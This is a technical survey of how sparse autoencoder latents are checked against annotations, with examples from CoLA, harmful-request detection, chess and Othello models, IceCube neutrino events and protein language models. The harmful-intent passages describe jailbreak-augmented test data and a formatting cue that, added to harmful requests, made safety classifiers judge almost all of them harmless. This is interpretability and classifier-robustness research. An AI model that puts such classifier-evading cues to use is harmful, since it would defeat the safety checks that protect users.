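Latent 122774 has an almost perfect score and a description that fits the task. Its weakness appeared only when the researchers changed the texts. They altered the test sets of eight tasks, for instance by translating them or changing how names were written, and found that latent probes were often less robust to the changes than linear probes. After translation into French, the "living room" latent's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64.

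The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the phrase "living room" into 15 languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and did not fire on the French one. Its description refers to a kind of room without specifying a language, so it is too broad. "Mentions of living rooms, mainly in English" would be more accurate. An English test set of any size would have missed this, because the meaning and the English wording always occurred together in it.

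Whether the latent is also at fault depends on the purpose of the test. The original annotations record whether a sentence contains a particular English phrase, and the latent detects that phrase almost perfectly, but it would not serve someone who wanted to find every mention of living rooms. A description therefore needs testing on examples that keep the meaning but change the wording, and on examples that keep the wording but change the meaning, such as "a living room-temperature superconductor", in which the two words are adjacent but do not form the phrase.

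The drop could also have occurred because the probe relied on irrelevant latents. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight best latents for the task and asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the French texts by just 0.024, compared with the drop of 0.35. Most of the drop must therefore come from how the relevant latent itself responds to French.

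Oddly, the latent ranked last, which was described as responding to laboratory equipment, did about as well on the French texts as the "living room" latent. Their AUCs were 0.648 and 0.640, which are effectively equal with 300 test examples. The researchers did not investigate further, but they suggest that either the description is poor or the French test set has some accidental property that the latent detects. In either case, the descriptions were an unreliable guide to which latent would work on new data.

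Translation does not always put latents at a disadvantage. Anthropic's study included a test set of requests translated into several languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. On this set, the classifier using latents had an AUC of 0.96, and the one using activations had 0.90. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues take this as evidence that latents may generalise better to other forms of text. But their classifier could draw on many latents, so it could succeed even if some of them responded only to English. The "living room" result concerns a single latent, whose description can fail even when a larger group of latents works well.

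### Errors in the annotations of CoLA

Many of the annotations in CoLA, one of the 113 datasets, are doubtful, though annotations have so far served as the correct answers. CoLA is a collection of sentences from linguistics publications, each marked as acceptable or unacceptable English. In an autoencoder with a million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent 369585 appears to fire on ungrammatical sentences. Its AUC was only 0.76, which would normally suggest that "ungrammatical text" is a poor description of the latent.

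They then read the sentences that CoLA marks as acceptable but on which the latent fired. These included "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco". To estimate how common such cases are, they had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority verdict differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them.

*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), which introduced CoLA, reports a similar check with human speakers. The annotators' majority judgment differed from CoLA's label on 13% of a sample of sentences. Individual annotators agreed with the majority on 93% of sentences on average, so some of the 13% may be sentences on which competent speakers disagree.

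The language models' majority vote can be wrong, so their higher figure does not mean that a quarter of CoLA's labels are wrong. The models also voted to reject "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is good English with an unusual word order. The latent fires strongly on this sentence too. Both the latent and the language models may be responding partly to how unusual a sentence is, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. If most of the language models share this bias, a majority vote can't remove it.

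The researchers compared three classifiers trained on CoLA's original annotations: latent 369585 alone, a probe on 128 latents, and a linear probe. On the sentences where the vote differed from CoLA's annotations, the single latent matched the vote most often, followed by the 128-latent probe, with the linear probe well behind. On the whole test set, all three matched the vote about as often as CoLA's annotations did.

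These two results constrain each other. Let $a$ be a classifier's accuracy on undisputed sentences, and let $d$ be the share of disputed sentences on which it agrees with the vote. If a quarter of the sentences are disputed, its overall accuracy against the vote is

$$0.75\,a+0.25\,d .$$

CoLA's annotations have $a=1$ and $d=0$, for a total of 0.75. A classifier with $d=0.3$ needs $a=0.9$ to reach the same total, and one with $d=0.6$ needs $a=0.8$. The single latent's lead on disputed sentences must therefore come with more errors on the undisputed ones. Success on disputed sentences is also easier than it sounds, because random guessing would give $d=0.5$ and a probe that reproduced CoLA's annotations perfectly would give $d=0$.

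The single latent probably does best on these sentences because its $k=1$ probe is too simple to learn the peculiarities of CoLA's annotations, whereas a linear probe can learn some of the errors along with the grammar. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that the linear probe can also be used to find faulty annotations. The sentences it most confidently classified as ungrammatical, although CoLA labels them grammatical, included "Susan hopes herself to sleep" and the earlier sentence about tobacco.

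A fair check of a latent's description includes reading the latent's apparent false positives before rejecting the description. It also includes reading a random sample of the sentences on which the latent and the annotations agree, because the false positives can reveal only annotation errors whose correction favours the latent. Missing annotations in protein databases cause a similar problem.

### Texts that differ in more than the annotated concept

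In another dataset, the task is to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. The labels are presumably correct, since whoever compiled the dataset knew where each text came from. The best latent has an AUC of 0.82. GPT-4o described it as responding to statistical or numerical data, but Kantamneni and colleagues looked at its activations and found that it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation.

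The cause was the last character of the texts. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The probes used only the activation vector at the last token, so this small formatting difference strongly influenced them. The latent is a reasonable detector of punctuation, and the fault is in how the dataset was put together. Testing on held-out texts from the same source does not help, because they have the same endings. A better test would remove the final punctuation and spaces from every text before running the model.

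Latent 106376 from the same autoencoder separates texts by length. It accounts for the perfect score on "text is short" in the table, where length is the annotated concept and only the description is wrong. It also reached AUCs of 0.988 to 0.991 on three datasets that label news articles by whether they belong to a given topic, with a different topic in each.

Topic cannot explain all three scores if the negative examples for each topic include articles on the other two. A latent gives each article a single number. If it gave the highest numbers to articles on one topic and the lowest to those on another, articles on the third would fall in between, and no cut-off could separate them from both. The positive and negative texts must therefore differ in something else, which Kantamneni and colleagues identify as length. Checking whether the same latent ranks first for several unrelated concepts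 is an easy way to find faults like this.

Ordinary probes can also reveal the punctuation fault. The researchers ran their linear probe for ChatGPT's writing on more than 2.5 million tokens of general text, and the tokens with the highest average scores were mostly punctuation. They still see two advantages in latents. Many latents already have descriptions on public websites, and a group of latents can show several influences on a classification, whereas a probe gives only one overall direction.

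Anthropic's study provides some evidence for the second advantage. One latent in its classifier counted strongly towards "harmless", although it responded to instructions for formatting academic papers. In the synthetic training data, such instructions occurred mostly in harmless requests. When Bricken, Marcus and colleagues added text of this kind to 300 harmful requests, the classifiers trained on latents and on activations both judged almost all of them harmless, which shows that both had learned the false clue.

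They also looked for weaknesses by inspecting the strongest examples for the activation classifier, but the phrases they found this way had much less effect on either classifier. In this case, examining the latents revealed the activation classifier's most serious fault, while examining that classifier directly did not. This supports using latents to check datasets, even where they make worse classifiers.

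### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more detailed comparison for a single concept, whether a user's request has harmful intent. The labels depend on what the user wants, not on whether the model refuses. The researchers took harmful and harmless requests from existing collections and added jailbreaks (wordings meant to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse) to some of the harmful ones. They also turned some harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained.

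The training set had 4,046 examples. An out-of-distribution set had another 3,850 examples, which came from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that did not occur in training. Performance on this second set shows whether a classifier generalizes to new kinds of request. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the classifiers again used layer 20.

Latents did poorly on the new requests, which surprised the researchers. They had expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to have fewer opportunities to rely on accidental differences between the training collections than a probe on the full activation vector.

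| Classifier | Requests like those in training | New collections and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of about 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Below the linear probe, even on the training set | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

No single latent matched the annotations closely enough to be labelled "harmful intent". Combining latents gave a close enough match on familiar requests but not on new ones. The researchers also continued training the autoencoders on conversations, in case the original training data had included too few. This closed about half of the gap to the linear probe, and sometimes most of it for the best single latent.

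Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which combines all active latents, to separate the effect of choosing latents from the quality of the autoencoder. On requests like those in training, the AUC was only 0.0018 lower than for a probe on the original activations. On new requests it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 with the autoencoder retrained on conversations. The reconstruction therefore lacks some information about harmful intent, which no selection of latents can restore. This may barely affect results on familiar requests because the probe can use other differences between the harmful and harmless collections instead.

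The comparison is slightly uneven because the linear probe benefited from a fault in the data that the latents had revealed. Early in the project, one of the best latents for separating the two collections turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, since all the harmful requests were instructions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. They say they might never have noticed the question-mark problem with linear probes alone, but also point out that Kantamneni and colleagues found comparable faults without latents.

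Because the linear probe scored almost perfectly, latents had no room to do noticeably better on this test. A harder task might have given a different picture of their strengths, though their weakness on new requests would remain. That weakness is consistent with the 113-dataset study, in which latent probes often did worse than linear probes on altered texts.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is correct. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could not capture it with a few latents. The model may use simple components that the autoencoder has learned badly or missed, and the loss in the reconstruction supports this explanation. The autoencoder may also represent accidental differences between the collections as clearly as it represents harm, in which case training a sparse probe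 would not favour the right latents.

Better training could help if the autoencoder has missed or distorted the components of harmful intent, but it would not produce a latent for harmful intent if the concept has no simple components, even though the linear probe separates the cases almost perfectly along one direction. Researchers cannot easily tell which explanation is right from ordinary text, because nobody knows which concepts the model uses. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest studying models trained on board games instead, where researchers have a much better idea of what those concepts are.

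## Board positions and simulated particle events: annotations generated by a program

A program can work out a chess position from the list of moves and record which piece, if any, is on each of the 64 squares. If its rules are right, it labels every square correctly, and it can easily annotate a million positions. A program can label the first letters of words just as reliably, but the contents of a square depend on all the moves so far, so a latent that only recognises individual tokens is much less likely to be mistaken for one that tracks a square.

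Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test of autoencoders in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They used two small language models, each with eight layers and activation vectors of 512 entries. One had learned from 16 million human chess games, the other from 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change to that player's colour. Both models receive only the moves. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without some record of the board position.

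The annotations are yes-or-no properties of the board position. Chess has 768 basic annotations, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. Othello has 128, one for each of two colours of disc on each square. For chess, the researchers added strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check. For each game, they trained more than 500 autoencoders, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on activations from the sixth layer.

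### One square through two measures

The first measure, coverage, concerns single latents. A latent counts as firing when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its highest observed activation. For each property $g$ in the set $G$, the program finds the latent with the best F1, then averages these best scores:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_i F_1(i,t;g)$$

Karvonen and colleagues tried ten values of $t$ from 0 to 0.9 and kept the best result, usually at 0.2 or below.

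Board reconstruction tests the latents as a group. Using 1,000 games, the program lists every property that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, it places a piece on a square whenever at least one latent listed for that piece on that square fires. The score is the F1 of the rebuilt position, excluding empty squares, averaged over all positions.

Take the square f3, and suppose that White has a knight there in 200 of 1,000 positions. Three latents respond to it:

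| What the latent mainly responds to | Firings | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight on f3 and pawn on e4 | 90 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Knight on f3 and castled king | 80 | 78 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Knight on f3 or d2 | 250 | 175 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

This property adds 0.78 to the coverage total because of the third latent, even though three in ten of that latent's firings are wrong. Reconstruction excludes it because its precision is too low. In a position where White has a knight on f3, a pawn on e4 and an uncastled king, the first latent fires, so the program correctly puts a knight on f3. If the pawn were on d4 instead, only the third latent would fire, and the program would leave f3 empty.

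If the first two latents overlap on 18 positions, together they detect 150 of the 200 knights with two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.85, which is better than any of the three latents alone. The actual score pools all the squares of a position. If 12 pieces count and the program places 10 correctly and one wrongly, the F1 is 20/23, or 0.87. The program applies the same any-latent rule that produced so many false positives for parts of speech, but here it only uses latents that have shown high precision.

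### The scores for chess and Othello

The table gives the best scores for the contents of squares. The random model has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Its autoencoders were trained, unlike the frozen dictionaries that some other studies use as a baseline.

| Measure | Linear probe | Autoencoder, trained model | Autoencoder, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
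| Chess reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents respond to a combination of pieces, like the first two in the example. Such a latent gives reliable evidence about several squares, even though it detects the piece on any one of them poorly. "Knight on f3" would be too broad a description, and coverage is low more because of this mismatch than because the autoencoder lacks information. The probes still score higher on both measures, so the latents do not capture everything the activations contain about the board.

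The exact values in the table are uncertain. A second table in the same paper gives different scores for chess, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. For Othello, the coverage scores may be too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) reused the test in *From States to Dynamics* and point out that it scores only the 128 properties that involve a disc but divides by all 192, three per square. A perfect autoencoder would therefore reach only 0.667. If the published figures include this division, the average over the scored properties is 0.78 for the trained model and 0.41 for the random one.

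An Othello board fills up from 4 discs to 64, so an average square holds a disc of a given colour in about 27% of positions. A latent that fired on every position would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.27, and so an F1 of 0.42. The random model's corrected score is almost the same, which supports the correction, since knowledge of the board isn't needed to explain that score. Reconstruction does not have this problem, because a latent that always fires fails the precision requirement.

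The strategic properties show how much the meaning of a score depends on the property:

| Chess property | Linear probe, F1 | Best latent, F1 | Best latent on random model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| *En passant* capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
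| Player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The 0.96 for having a queen is not impressive, because a latent on the random model reaches 0.93. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so the move number alone predicts this label well. For giving check, the probe's score shows that the information is in the activations, but the best latent barely improves on the random model. The low score for forks may not be due to the autoencoder, since the probe also does poorly. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent forks linearly, and possibly not at all.

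A latent can also get a perfect score for a trivial reason. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so a latent could detect check from that one character. Another shortcut is possible because most pieces have not moved early in a game, so a latent that tracks the position in the text can "reconstruct" much of the board. The researchers therefore ignored pieces on their starting squares. This lowered the reconstruction score of an autoencoder on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, from 0.52 to 0.01.

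The measures are still useful for comparing autoencoders. Those with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096, although the two sizes did not differ on the usual measures of sparsity and preserved model performance. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs with roughly the same L0, between 184 and 260, and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. The probe for the board was 99.4% accurate on the same layer, so the low scores are due to the autoencoders and not to information missing from the model.

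### Three checks on latents for neutrino events

Physics simulations also provide annotations for large numbers of events. IceCube is a neutrino detector made of light sensors in the Antarctic ice. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a model that estimates a neutrino's direction from the light pulses IceCube records. The model summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the vectors from three quarters of a sample of one million simulated events.

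The main concepts for the particle events come from simple calculations on the pulses. The detector flags a pulse as auxiliary if it did not record the pulse in full, and such pulses are more likely to be noise. An event is "clean" if auxiliary pulses make up less than 5% of both its pulses and its total charge, which measures the light received. It is "auxiliary-dominated" if they make up more than 90% of the pulses and more than 80% of the charge. The program applies these definitions without error, but the flag is only a sign of noise, so a latent that matches it perfectly would not necessarily be a noise detector.

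The researchers first checked for association by ranking the latents by AUC on one set of events and retesting the leading candidates on another. Latent 640 separated bright, clean events from dim, auxiliary-dominated ones with a held-out AUC of 0.91.

The second check, selectivity, tests whether a related property explains this result. Clean events in the sample tend to be brighter, so a latent for brightness could look like one for cleanliness. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore matched positive and negative events on total charge, number of pulses, number of non-auxiliary pulses and true direction, then recalculated the AUC. Latent 640's AUC fell to 0.79, but it still passed. The latent also distinguished bright clean events from dim clean ones, with an AUC of 0.82, so the researchers describe it as a latent for "bright-clean" events.

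This check distinguished two latents that a reader of their strongest examples could easily have described the same way. Among the 1% of events that most activated latent 946, clean events were 15 times as common as in the data as a whole, and the figure for latent 640 was almost identical. But latent 946 had an AUC of only 0.60, which fell to 0.51 after matching, and the researchers rejected it.

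Matching is not always possible. Latent 195, which responds to auxiliary activity, had an AUC of 0.84 and kept it after the matching that the researchers could carry out. They could not find pairs of events that differed in class but had the same number of non-auxiliary pulses, because that number almost completely determines whether an event is clean or auxiliary-dominated.

The third check is causal relevance: whether setting the latent to zero changes the model's output. Removing a latent that fires often disturbs the reconstruction of many events, whatever the latent represents. Compared with rarely active latents, it would look important for that reason alone. The researchers therefore compared each removal with 20 removals of other latents that had similar firing rates. If $T$ is the effect of removing the tested latent, its score is

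$$z=\frac{T-\text{mean}(T_{\text{control}})}{\text{sd}(T_{\text{control}})} .$$

To count as causal, a latent needs a score with an absolute value of at least 2 and an effect above a fixed minimum, which is 0.05 degrees for the direction estimate. The pool of controls excludes latents that fire on more than 30% of events. If the researchers applied this exclusion when choosing controls for latent 195, which fires on 49% of events, none of those controls could have closely matched its firing rate.

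Latent 640 failed this check for direction. Removing it raised the error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for the controls, while replacing the whole vector with its average moved the estimate by 56 degrees. The researchers then trained a second output on the same vectors to predict the size of the direction error. Removing latent 640 increased the predicted error by about 36%, far more than the controls did. Its counterparts in three other autoencoders, trained from different random starting points, gave the same two results. Whether a model "uses" a latent therefore depends on which output one tests.

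Removing latent 973 raised the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees. Its average activation rose steadily with an event's total charge, which suggests the description "brightness", but the latent distinguished high-charge from low-charge events with an AUC of only 0.53. A latent's average activation over thousands of events can follow a concept closely even when the latent is almost useless for classifying individual events.

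### Single latents, sparse probes and full probes on the same events

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also compared single latents with k-sparse and full linear probes on measurements of an event's shape. Because these are numbers rather than yes-or-no concepts, the table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that a probe explains on held-out events.

| Measurement | Probe on full vector | Probe on all latents | Best single latent | Latents needed for 90% of the all-latent result |
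|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Linearity | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of charge | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For the first three measurements, the autoencoder kept the information but spread it across many latents. Some information about the concentration of charge is missing even from all the latents combined. The last column gives upper limits, because the selection method adds latents step by step and may miss a smaller set. Similarly, for the size of the direction error, a full probe separated the events with the largest errors from those with the smallest with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the checks.

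A latent missing at one layer may exist at another. At the final layer, the best latent for an event's depth in the detector had an AUC of 0.60. An autoencoder trained on the second layer had a latent for depth with an AUC of 0.99, which hardly changed after matching.

### Correct annotations for the wrong concept

A program annotates only the properties it has been written to compute. In Othello, the obvious choice is the colour of each disc. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes for "black", "white" or "empty" never exceeded 75% accuracy. Always guessing the most common answer for each square and move gives about 62%. Accuracy rose to 99.6% when the annotations were changed to "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move.

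Both sets of annotations are correct, and one can convert either into the other by tracking whose turn it is. But the conversion requires multiplication, and a linear probe can only add its inputs. If $s$ is $1$ for a disc that belongs to the player to move and $-1$ for one that belongs to the opponent, and $u$ is $1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is, then a disc is black when $s\times u=1$.

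The choice affects latents just as much. Suppose a latent detects "my disc on d3" perfectly, and that both disc colours and both players' turns are equally common. If the latent is scored against "black disc on d3", half of its firings count as wrong and it misses half of the black discs, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Someone who trusted the annotations because a program had produced them would wrongly conclude that the latent was inaccurate.

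Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on this distinction. They added the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations, as if a disc had changed sides, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by using only positions in which White is to move. In that sample "white" and "mine" mean the same thing, so the scores cannot show which description is right. For example, one of their chess latents fires on a knight on e7 when White is to move and on a knight on e2 when Black is to move. The researchers suggest that it detects an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back row. In a sample where White is always to move, "black knight on e7" would fit it equally well.

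Even the annotation "mine" needs care. An Othello player with no legal move loses the turn, and Cao and colleagues note that their game records do not mark this. A program that inferred the player from whether the move number is odd or even would get every position wrong from one missed turn until the next. Cao and colleagues therefore replay each game under the full rules.

Other concepts are missing from the list of squares. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can detect which discs the latest move has flipped, with an F1 of 0.97, and Cao and colleagues found that a linear probe can separate legal from illegal moves, with an AUC of 0.94. A latent for either concept could score badly on every property in the original Othello test. In the neutrino study, one direction in the 256-dimensional space accounted for 98% of the direction estimate's total sensitivity. Its cosine similarity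 with each validated latent was at most 0.15, and it matched none of the concepts the researchers had named. But this sensitivity came from a minority of events, and for the typical event the same direction explained almost nothing.

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program that searched, for each latent in a model of 6-by-6 Othello, for a decision tree that predicts when the latent fires. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about listed game properties. In the first layer, 36% of the autoencoder's latents had a tree with an F1 above 0.99, but in the sixth only 7% did. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions barely changed the model's accuracy in choosing legal moves, so poor reconstruction probably doesn't explain the drop. Zhang then tried random forests, which combine many trees, to test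 whether single trees were too simple. The main obstacle was the list of properties, which was inadequate for 13 to 20% of the units in the analysis.

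## Protein domains and image attributes: annotations broader than the latents

Zhang's list of Othello properties left out some of what the model's units respond to. Biologists have a far longer list for proteins, but many of its annotations cover hundreds of positions, and a latent may fire on only one or two of those positions. The latent's recall over positions is then close to zero, even if it fires on every protein with that annotation and no others.

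A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, and protein language models treat each residue as a token. Meta trained the ESM-2 family of these models to predict hidden residues from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders with 10,240 latents each on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters, six layers and activation vectors of 320 entries. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins annotated by experts. Some concepts concern single residues, such as those that take part in a chemical reaction. Others are motifs, which are short patterns of residues, or domains, which are larger units with their own structure or function.

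### Choosing latents on one half of the proteins

Simon and Zou sampled 50,000 proteins with fewer than 1,024 residues and split them in half. They kept a concept only if the first half contained more than 10 domains or more than 1,500 residues labelled with it. They divided each latent's activation by its maximum over the sample, so that a threshold of 0.5 means half the maximum for every latent. For each pair of latent and concept, they tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and used the one with the best F1.

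With 10,240 latents, 433 concepts and five thresholds, each layer has about 22 million combinations, and some will score well by luck. To guard against this, Simon and Zou selected the latent with the highest F1 for each concept on the first half of the proteins and reported its F1 on the second half. They also counted the latent-concept pairs with an F1 above 0.5 on both halves.

This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because evolution produces families of similar proteins and a random split can put members of the same family in both halves. A latent that responds to one well-represented family would then pass the second test as easily as the first. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), a later study of the same small model, reduces this problem by including at most one protein from each large family of near-identical proteins.

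### Two residues in a domain of hundreds

Latent 7653 fires on two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which occur in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In the second half of the data, it fires on both positions in all 45 of these enzymes and nowhere else, so its precision is perfect. Its recall is 0.011 because the annotation covers the entire domain. If each enzyme has one such domain, the latent fires on 90 of about 8,200 annotated residues.

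Simon and Zou's remedy is to count recall by domain:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct firings}}{\text{all firings}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{domains with at least one correct firing}}{\text{all domains}} .$$

| How recall is counted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By residue | 1.00 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| By domain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new score is a better guide to whether the latent is related to tyrosine recombinases, but it no longer measures how many of the domain's residues the latent fires on, as the original recall did. It measures how many domains the latent fires in at least once. A latent that fired on all of the roughly 180 residues in each domain would get the same new score as latent 7653, even though it would need a very different description. "Tyrosine recombinase domain" is too broad for latent 7653, which is better described as "two conserved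 positions in tyrosine recombinase domains". No Swiss-Prot annotation tests that narrower description directly.

Recall by domain is also easier for long domains. A latent that fires on a random 1% of residues has an 84% chance ($1-0.99^{180}$) of firing at least once in a domain of 180 residues, but only a 10% chance in a motif of 10 residues. Such a latent still won't get a high F1 when the concept is rare, because nearly all its firings will fall outside the domain, so its precision will be low.

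Precision can mislead too, since it still counts residues while recall counts domains. For example, a latent might fire on 50 residues in each of all ten domains of some type, each in a different protein, and on one residue in each of 100 unrelated proteins. Its precision would be 500/600, or 0.83, and its recall by domain would be 1, for an F1 of 0.91. Yet 100 of the 110 proteins it fires on would not contain the domain. Anyone using the latent to find proteins would need to measure precision by protein as well.

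### Latents with a match and latents without one

By this measure, Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 matches per layer, covering up to 143 of the 433 concepts. The model's own neurons (here, the 320 entries of the activation vector) gave at most 46 matches per layer and covered 15 concepts. A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features for ESM-2 instead of 2,548.

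Part of the gap between latents and neurons arises because there are 32 times as many latents. Of the 10,240 latents, 2,548 (25%) match a concept, compared with 46 of the 320 neurons (14%). The number of distinct concepts matched is the more informative comparison, because twenty latents for parts of the same domain count as twenty matches but only one concept. However, the larger number of latents cannot explain the result by itself. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained autoencoders of the same size on the shuffled model, no latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid.

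Simon and Zou also report that Swiss-Prot concepts describe fewer than 20% of latents across layers, which seems to conflict with the 25% figure. The likely reason is that their method counts latent-concept pairs, so a latent that matches two concepts counts twice. Alternatively, the lower figure may be an average over layers.

Either way, at least three quarters of the latents have no match, but they may still have a clear meaning. The 433 concepts do not include the amino acids themselves, so a latent that detects glycine with an F1 of 0.995 may count as unmatched. Another latent, 8386, responds to a structural pattern called a hexapeptide beta helix, which Swiss-Prot does not annotate.

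To examine latents beyond the list, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe about 1,200 of them and then predict, from each description, how strongly new proteins would activate the latent. The median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.72. How well a latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept was almost unrelated to how well its description predicted activations (the correlation was 0.11). The test does not cover every unmatched latent, because they left out those that too few proteins activated strongly. It also uses only the maximum activation in each protein, so a description could score well while giving the wrong position.

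A few latents are broader than the annotation. Three latents with similar decoder directions all matched the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped domain in the outer membrane of bacteria. One, with an F1 of 0.998, responds specifically to these receptors. The other two, at 0.793 and 0.611, also fire on other beta barrels, which lowers their precision. All three pass the F1 cut-off of 0.5 and so receive the same description, which is accurate only for the first. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded that ESM-2 combines generic and family-specific latents to represent a protein, so a single level of annotation cannot suit them all.

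### A missing Nudix motif

Latent 939 fires on one conserved residue in the Nudix box, a motif that binds metal ions in a family of enzymes. Swiss-Prot marks the motif in every protein that strongly activates the latent except one. The activation in that protein is almost certainly correct, although it counts as a false positive against Swiss-Prot's annotations. The residues around it closely resemble the annotated motifs, and InterPro, another protein database, lists a Nudix motif for the protein, though it doesn't confirm the motif's location.

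Missing annotations are a different problem from the wrong ones in CoLA. An expert who adds a motif to Swiss-Prot has evidence for it, but a missing entry may only mean that nobody has looked. Missing entries therefore make a latent's precision look too low. They also reduce the number of domains counted, which can raise or lower measured recall.

Simon and Zou also found that latent 436 fired on a protein with no annotation for the peptidase S1 domain, although other databases report that the protein has it. A third latent fires next to the places where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound. Most of the proteins it responds to have no annotations for these sites, so Simon and Zou used the annotated sites in one protein to suggest where the sites are in the others. These suggestions still need to be validated.

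They conclude that false positives often indicate missing annotations, but three selected examples cannot show how often this happens. To estimate that, a biologist would need to check a random sample of a latent's false positives without knowing which ones the latent fired on. Such estimates will matter more as latents are applied to more proteins. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that precomputed latent activations are already public for 6.8 billion proteins, far more than experts could check.

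### Larger models and other annotations

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) applied the same measure to a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. They trained two autoencoder designs, TopK and Matryoshka, on both this model and the small one, with 20,480 latents in each autoencoder. The table gives the share of concepts for which at least one latent reached an F1 above 0.5, with a range where the two designs differ.

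| Type of concept | Number of concepts | 3-billion model | 8-million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 75–76% | 20–28% |
| Regions | 55 | 35–36% | 18–24% |
| Short motifs | 37 | 14–16% | 5–8% |
| All types | 476 | 49% | 15–20% |

The larger model did better on every type in the table. The measure was the same for both models, so it cannot explain this gap. It may explain part of the difference between domains and motifs, because recall by domain favours long annotations. The share of concepts matched also depends on the autoencoder. On the same small model, Simon and Zou had matched 143 of 433 concepts (33%) after testing several autoencoders for each layer and choosing the one that scored best on these annotations.

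*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison less favourable to latents, with scores for individual concepts on two sizes of ESM-2. Of 15 domain types, latents scored lower than the model's main activation vectors on eight in the 8-million-parameter model and on ten in the 650-million-parameter model. For protein kinase domains in the larger model, latents scored 0.786, the neurons inside its layers 0.930 and the main activation vectors 0.984. These results are compatible with a large count of matching latents, because each additional latent for part of a domain raises the count but not the score per concept.

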